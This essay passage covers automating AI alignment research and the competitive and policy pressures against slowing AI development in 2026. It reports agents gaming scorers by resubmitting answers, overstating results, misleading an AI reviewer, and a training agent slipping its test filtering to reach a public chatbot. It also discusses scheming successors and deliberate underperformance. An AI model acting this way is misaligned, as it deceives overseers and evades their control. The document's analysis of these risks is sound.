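In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim to build one before they aim for an aligned superintelligence. He reasons that an alignment MVP can't be harder to build, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP, which would then speed up the remaining work. An alignment MVP might also be possible even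 if people could never build an aligned superintelligence on their own.

The plan then has three steps:

- AI systems become as good at alignment research as the top experts. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control to be capable of this too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors.
- Developers run a very large number of copies, each working much faster than a person.
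- The copies help to align a slightly more capable successor, which then helps to align the next one.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, describes the last step, in which each generation of agents works with human researchers to gather evidence on whether the next generation is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The researchers combine the evidence into a single probability. If the risk looks low enough, the new agents start work, and their jobs include assessing the generation after them. People do a smaller share of the research each time. Developers have to establish by some other means that the first generation isn't scheming, and each jump in ability has to be small enough for the existing agents to cope with.

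Such a chain can fail even if each step is fairly reliable. If developers have an independent 5 percent chance of approving a scheming successor at each generation, their chance of avoiding that mistake for ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A later generation of AI might discover an earlier mistake, but a scheming one would have no reason to report it.

Carlsmith points out that an alignment MVP doesn't require a handoff. People could keep reviewing the research as it appeared and step in only when they saw a problem. This works only if they are able to recognise problems in the research.

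### What people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results. People judge some alignment research by whether a number improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. A larger part resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run an experiment, argue about what it means, and then run another that could prove one of them wrong. For instance, researchers trained models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned, which anyone with a similar model can test. Carlsmith thinks people judge this kind of work fairly well, and he expects AI to automate it about as readily as physics or biology. It is easier than biology in some ways, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

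The rest is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes deciding which dangers to prepare for, assessing an alignment method that nobody can test yet, and weighing all the evidence that a system is safe. Work in philosophy and long-range forecasting is also hard to check, and experts in those fields disagree far more persistently than physicists do. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

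He expects people to need much more conceptual research before they can safely build superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP mainly requires more of the experimental work that researchers already do. He would therefore automate that work first and use it to learn how far to trust AI with the conceptual research. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training and see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find out which review methods help people notice them. These experiments would show how well a method works on questions that somebody can already answer. Developers would still have to trust the method on other questions without a direct test, but they would have more evidence for doing so than they would without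 the experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false mathematical proofs that language models have written in ordinary prose. If a model instead writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer program can check every step, so readers don't have to trust the model or follow the argument. They only have to make sure that the theorem stated in the formal language is the one they wanted proved.

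Little alignment research can be checked this way at present. A computer could check a proof that an AI system never sends data through a particular channel, because that property is easy to state exactly. But researchers have no agreed formal statement of "this system is honest" or "this system will not seek power", so a proof would depend on a definition that people had judged by thinking about it. Even for the provably safe designs hoped for in Plan A, the hard part would still be conceptual, and much of the work would be finding the right thing to prove. For now, alignment research is better compared to experimental science, where people eventually catch most errors but often believe them for years first.

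### Tests of automated AI research

AI agents already do well at improving a model when a computer can score the result. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents took a small model from the Chinese Qwen family that had not been trained for chat and trained it further for 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000. Its average score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own finished version. The agents also matched the developer on a second set of tasks held back for testing. They combined known methods and fixed faults that their own measurements revealed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI has gone further internally, with Sol working from a fairly vague instruction.

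Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents that had never seen the technique had to invent one that improved a model by as much, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already learned of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

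In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors, who were best placed to judge, graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that most earlier tests set narrow tasks with easily verified answers, so they could not have revealed this weakness. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and a grader who has spent months on one answer may undervalue a different one.

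Ordinary research work falls somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including planning research projects, and graded the models' work by the standards the institute applies to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

The companies' own figures suggest that AI is now doing much of the work anyway. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution because models in Epoch's test exaggerated their results. The estimate also depends on what counts as leading. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had said in June that people made only a single-digit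 percentage of directional decisions between major changes of approach.

An outside assessment supports this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of the increase. This is compatible with the failures in Epoch's test, because a company can double its pace by automating engineering and experiments while people still supply the most original ideas.

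Such tests also go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A developer may therefore not know when its models have reached the first step of the plan.

### Experiments on alignment research

Superalignment's researchers had studied a small-scale version of their problem, in which a weak AI model supervises a stronger one as people might one day supervise superintelligence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had to train a strong model using only a weak model's unreliable labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

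Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they hadn't used to develop it. But when the team tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, results improved by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly, since it tried only one way of drawing out the model's judgements.

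The copies also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed the answer to a single question, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The copies found other loopholes even after the researchers patched the ones they knew about.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety rules. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents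 had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven. The comparison favored the agents, though, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The trained models also became slightly worse at following instructions in all ten cases. Each drop was small enough to pass the team's check, which could rule out only a serious loss of ability.

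Chen and colleagues then tested something close to the plan's last step. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score in a behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it was optimizing for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

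A version of the paper has a more modest and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). AI systems can now do useful alignment research where somebody has already identified a fault and found a way to measure it. The hidden failures that worry Kokotajlo are, almost by definition, ones that nobody has a way to measure.

### Whether many copies equal many researchers

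Running enough AI agents for the plan's second step looks easy. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by an upper estimate, nearly two billion AI agents could soon run at once if they use cheap models. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent's work cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

However, copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues let nine copies choose their own directions, the copies soon converged on a few approaches. Giving each copy a different, loosely described starting point kept their approaches varied and produced better results sooner. In the later experiment, 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, which already dominated the literature. Chen and colleagues found that variety made no clear difference to the scores, and neither did starting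 from a human researcher's idea. Many similar researchers may be good enough for improving a known method, but they might not be for inventing an unfamiliar one.

Similar errors are a bigger problem than similar ideas. Suppose *N* copies judge the same question, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as accurate as averaging

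*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent judges and a million are worth 10. In general the crowd is never worth more than 1/ρ judges, however large it grows. Yitz's assumption that thousands of copies would contribute as much as ten fast colleagues is therefore reasonable for questions of judgement. It is much too low for work that people can divide up, since a thousand copies can run a thousand different experiments. The agents in the later experiment did benefit from one another's findings. When Chen and colleagues took away their shared forum in a single trial, the team closed 17 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23 percent.

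### Work that looks right and is wrong

Soares expects that people and AI systems working together on alignment will settle on wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen even if the AI systems had no hidden goals. Developers train research agents on human approval. Where people judge badly, that training favours work that looks right to them, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might name the file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

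Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the next generation of AI is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems acquire their character, they may provide only as much evidence as one result, which would leave the risk at 33 percent, or no evidence at all. Copies of one model, trained on the same data, are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has written down.

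Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, the decisive experiment might be releasing the system, and by then it would be too late to correct the theory.

Carlsmith replies that AI research only has to be as good as the work of top human experts, which people already have ways to recognise. People can also judge how the work was produced. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one. Similarly, researchers who know how a model behaves on thousands of questions with known answers have grounds for trusting or doubting it on others. Companies also want reliable AI researchers in medicine and engineering, so alignment researchers won't have to solve the problem alone.

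Simple precautions also help. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test in which one team hides errors in a large body of research and another tries to find them with AI help. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents were not good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of research.

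This objection is strongest when researchers combine all their evidence into one judgement about whether to proceed. People could make that judgement themselves, but they would have to base it on far more research than anyone could read.

### A helper that holds back

A misaligned system might deliberately do worse research than it could, or leave a flaw in the method meant to control its successor. Careful review is less effective against such sabotage than against honest mistakes. As Carlsmith notes, a manager who checks an employee's code may catch every accidental bug and still miss one that the employee hid on purpose.

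He sees three ways out. Scheming might not arise in the systems developers want to use. It might arise, but developers could detect it or train it away. Or they might get good research from a scheming system by checking everything it produced, which he finds "quite scary". The second possibility depends on the audits discussed in the previous section, and the third depends on the kind of checking that is hardest for conceptual work.

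Deliberate underperformance by a model is easiest to detect on tasks that can be scored. If a model solved difficult engineering problems but did poorly on alignment problems of similar difficulty, developers would have reason to be suspicious. This comparison doesn't work for conceptual research. Developers can't train a model well on work they can't grade, so a poor result could reflect a lack of skill.

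Developers could also choose a helper too weak to plot successfully. Sonnet's work on the more capable Opus shows that a weaker model can do some of this training. But these models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and a helper weak enough to be harmless might be far less capable than the system that needs aligning.

The evidence on cheating in these experiments is only mildly reassuring. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent repeated a run in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of those eight ranked among the top three methods for its fault. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

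### Capabilities research gets the same help

If AI doubles the speed of all research, alignment is no more likely to be ready in time. A simple calculation shows what would have to be different. Let *r* be the amount of alignment work still to do, divided by the amount of capabilities work left before AI becomes dangerous. Let *q* be the usefulness of an hour of AI labour in alignment, relative to an hour in capabilities. If AI does all the work in both fields, alignment finishes first when its share of AI labour is at least

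*r* ÷ (*r* + *q*).

The table gives the share of AI labour that alignment needs. This share does not depend on the total amount of labour, because adding copies without changing how they are divided brings both finishing dates forward equally.

| Usefulness of AI in alignment | Alignment work is a quarter of the capabilities work | The two are equal | Alignment work is four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
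| As useful as in capabilities | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Half as useful | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| A fifth as useful | 56% | 83% | 95% |

The fifth that OpenAI promised would have been enough only in the most favourable of these nine cases. The calculation leaves out human researchers, who may matter most where AI is least useful. It also assumes that doubling the labour in a field doubles its progress. If progress in each field grew only with the square root of labour, the share of labour that alignment needs in the middle case would rise from 67 to 80 percent.

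AI may be less useful for alignment research than for capabilities research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research can always fall back on objective measures, such as revenue, and can recover from failure by trying again. On this view, the difference may be a fact of logic that no amount of effort would remove. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern based on their own experiments, in which agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. More serious faults may appear only when a system has worked on its own for days. They worry that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

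Carlsmith observes, however, that the difficulty of checking research slows capabilities too. Models cheat on the kind of programming tasks that capabilities research needs, and an AI adviser that flatters can ruin a company's research plan as easily as a safety case. He takes only limited comfort from this, because a failed training run wastes money, while a failed safety case could be catastrophic. Karnofsky's answer was that alignment needn't keep pace for long if one decisive success is enough, which amounts to hoping that *r* in the table is small.

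A developer could also change the share of AI labour that goes to alignment. If it paused capabilities work, all of that labour could go to alignment, and the calculation would no longer apply. How long the developer could pause would depend on its rivals.

### Too little compute for alignment

AI systems that do alignment research need compute both to run and for their experiments. A company that gave its alignment team a large AI workforce but few chips for experiments would get many untested proposals. The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a warning that even a public, specific promise of compute may not be kept.

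Carlsmith calls shortages of this kind "extremely serious" and says he has no clever solution. He says developers simply have to provide the compute, staff and time. Some of the research is cheap enough to avoid this problem. For example, a charity or a university could have paid for the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

But their disappointing trial on a production model shows the limits of cheap experiments. Methods that agents discover on small models often exploit quirks of those models, so somebody eventually has to test the methods on the largest models, which only a few companies can do. If ordinary training produced scheming systems, researchers might have to repeat the early stages of training many times with different methods, which Carlsmith expects could quickly become very expensive.

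### Months or years

Karnofsky thinks that a few months with safe, roughly human-level systems might be enough for the alignment research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment will "obviously" take more than three months, and asked when anyone had ever solved such a deep problem that quickly. He pointed to hidden failures and repeated restarts. He also argued that a developer probably can't build an aligned superintelligence while moving as fast as possible, just as a carmaker can't make a safe car without spending money on safety features such as seat belts and airbags.

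Their disagreement is partly about how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 30 years, and AI can make the work it speeds up go 50 times faster. If it could speed up everything, the job would take about seven months. If 10 percent of the original time were spent waiting for things AI can't speed up, such as long training runs, those three years would remain and the total would be about three and a half years.

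Existing experiments don't show how long researchers would have to wait. Agents have worked quickly on faults that appear within minutes in small models. But if each of the restarts that Kokotajlo expects required two months of retraining, three of them would take six months, however fast the researchers could think.

Karnofsky and Kokotajlo also define success differently. Karnofsky would count a demonstration alarming enough to change government policy as a success, and AI researchers could plausibly produce one within months. Carlsmith likewise thinks that automated research could produce valuable evidence of danger even if it never solved alignment. Kokotajlo is asking how long it would take to align a superintelligence well enough to trust it, and his estimate of years seems much more realistic for that goal.

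A few months of AI labour might persuade people that they need several years, if the evidence is clear and someone is willing to act on it. Kokotajlo doesn't regard several years as safe either, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments carried out Plan A.

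## Whether companies and governments will hold back

Several years of alignment research would help only if nobody built a dangerous system in the meantime. A company or country that waits gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, so many people expect that none will. Theorists have found some conditions under which they might wait, and the events of 2026 provide some early evidence on whether those conditions hold.

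### Why racing can be rational

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

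Take two teams with μ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε ÷ 2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

*s* = 1 ÷ (2*e*).

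At an enmity of 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams take every precaution. With *n* teams, the formula becomes *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1, so five teams at an enmity of 1 face an 80 percent chance of disaster.

More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know how capable they are. A leader with a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners, and in this model that outweighs the extra care a leader takes when it knows it is far ahead. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

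| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

This result seems to count against Plan A, which would make AI research public, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In this model, secrecy makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain. The longer a firm can hide a new capability, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the slowdown. Real AI companies watch each other's releases and revise their plans constantly,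 so the second model seems closer to their situation.

In that model, disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can last. When the risk is the same however far ahead the AI gets, two level firms both do better by slowing down if the yearly disaster rate from racing exceeds

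(1 − *g*) × (yearly growth in profits from racing),

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing raised profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moved at half the top speed, the threshold would be 10 percent a year. Firms that cared only about profit would therefore run an enormous risk with everyone else's lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to others.

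### When winning could destroy the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. A government that took AI takeover seriously would consider takeover much worse than losing, which would change its incentives.

Suppose two equally matched countries value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both, the figure that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses is sure to come first, but its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 if *C* is greater than about 2.3. A government that feared catastrophe this much would pause if it expected its rival to pause too.

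If the rival races, however, pausing achieves nothing in this example, because the risk remains and the rival takes the prize. Both countries pausing and both countries racing are therefore stable outcomes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Greater fear of the risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but each government still has to believe that the other will hold back, which is why so much of Plan A concerns inspections.

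Roussel and colleagues also consider what happens when one country is ahead. The leading country, if frightened, may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the country behind may treat the pause as its only chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A pause is easier if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence can be built. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account. It describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect racing to harm them, because coming second would be worse. On this account, voluntary pauses will probably fail because they don't change these incentives.

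All these models treat a country as one player with settled preferences. But a president, a defence ministry and several companies may each assign a different value to *C*, and some may never have thought about it.

### What earlier technologies suggest

Nuclear weapons provide the most encouraging precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the treaty shows a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. He thinks countries have even more reason to restrain AI, because nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owners and a president can't use them to win a struggle for power at home.

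The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much more to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries than to stop the countries that already had them from building more. The Soviet stockpile kept growing, and the world total peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. An AI agreement would have to restrain the companies and countries that are already ahead.

Biological weapons show how restraint can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Because nobody could check compliance, the treaty restrained the countries that meant to keep it and gave the Soviet Union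 an advantage.

Optimists often argue that public alarm will grow as people see more of AI. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the danger they perceive, and that they have been perceiving more of it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the true increase may be smaller than 30 points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

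Kokotajlo says in his 80,000 Hours interview that almost everyone he knew in the field had expected the public to worry about jobs and dismiss superintelligence. They were wrong about superintelligence. But people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. These polls show that a politician who proposed a slowdown would find support for it, but not that ignoring the issue would lose a politician an election.

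### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could change what the public or governments are willing to do. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz compares the possible effect with that of Covid. In January 2020, almost nobody would have predicted that governments would soon close most businesses and hand out trillions in cash.

An AI incident can also make governments less willing to hold back, because an attack that shows AI is dangerous also shows it is powerful. In the example of the two countries, an attack raises the harm each side expects from a catastrophe, but it may also raise the value each places on winning. An official who learns that AI agents can break into a well-defended company may want stricter rules, or may want the military to have such agents before China does. People can also easily deny that an incident shows AI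 is dangerous, because most incidents have ordinary causes. After the Hugging Face attack, anyone who wished to could blame badly configured tests.

Officials are more likely to act well if they already have a sensible measure ready. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports some preparation despite doubts about how severe the risks are, and warns that a backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. It instead recommends specifying in advance when automated AI research would become too risky, and giving companies incentives to respond when they reach that point.

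The American government moved both toward and away from restraint during 2026. Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation. After Mythos, it abruptly ordered export controls and a halt to the deployment of Claude, out of concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. Yet in late September, after months of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

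### Words

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify when to use these tools to slow development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fudenberg and Koh. *America First*, an essay by a writer who does not favour an immediate global slowdown, still argues that there is a strong case for building the tools before they are needed.

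In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the call. Their support matters more than most signatories' because they run the companies that would have to slow down. But none of them was obliged to act, and each could keep waiting for the others to slow down.

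*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from OpenAI, that a company holding back alone can lose ground, as the race models predict. OpenAI proposes that companies stop at agreed thresholds until they can show that their safeguards work. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

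Condon reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump made his remark about brakes soon afterwards. Sharing information could build some of the trust needed to cooperate in a trust dilemma, but neither government agreed to limit anything.

### Voluntary steps

OpenAI's two pauses went further. After the Hugging Face attack, the company suspended research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated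 that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitored.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent in training exploited weak filtering in its test environment to reach a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The company halted training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models, but kept ChatGPT running. It also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

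The first pause lasted two weeks and the second was shorter. If alignment takes more than a year, as Kokotajlo expects, the two together come to less than a tenth of the time needed. OpenAI used both pauses mainly to repair its defences, and resumed once it had improved them. The pauses were a reasonable way to deal with leaky test environments, but they are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for a year over a problem it did not know how to fix.

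Even so, the pauses count against the most cynical view, that no leading company would ever delay its work for safety. OpenAI could have patched the filter and carried on. It also slowed work on Astra in August because the model might have a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and added safeguards. By mid-November it had released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

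Anthropic responded to its own incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training, according to the Beijing newspaper. The company itself decides which training counts as non-essential.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary as well. Its name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Audits could make it harder to hide new capabilities, which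 Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests would help, but the accord does not restrict what companies train.

### Binding limits

The order against Claude was binding, but it concerned who could use a finished model. Amodei's November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", proposes laws that would apply earlier, during training. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

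If takeoff ran through five such generations, the waits would add 10 to 15 months in total, at the stage when companies would otherwise be moving fastest. That is roughly the minimum time Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs. But the law would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or companies could advance in many steps that each fell just below the limit.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. That suspicion is fair for audits and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionally more. It fits the waiting period less well, because only companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, would have to wait. Congress could test Amodei's motives by exempting companies far from the frontier and seeing whether he still supported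 the bill, though the public may need a rule even if a company gains from it.

### Why restraint may not last

AI companies need fast growth to justify the spending they have already promised. A short research pause doesn't have to reduce revenue, as OpenAI showed by keeping its products running, but a long pause would reduce it once customers could buy something better elsewhere.

Companies and officials can cite fear of China as a reason to continue, which sounds more respectable than money. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, the American Enterprise Institute replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", Roussel and colleagues report. It noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the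 United States and its allies must stay ahead, four months before Amodei asked for a slowdown. A company can consistently hold both positions if it wants an agreed slowdown that preserves the American lead, but China may not agree to that.

The AI industry also spends money to oppose limits. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. A slowdown would most affect a few rich, well-informed companies, while its benefits would be spread across many people who are mostly occupied with other things.

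Companies can easily change rules that they write for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a critical level of danger, and this rule slowed Astra. But the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, subject to oversight by a board committee. The April 2025 version also said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful company could then lower the standard for a more careful one, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, apparently to make it stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement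 learning, but described full safety cases as "aspirational".

### Regulating at home first

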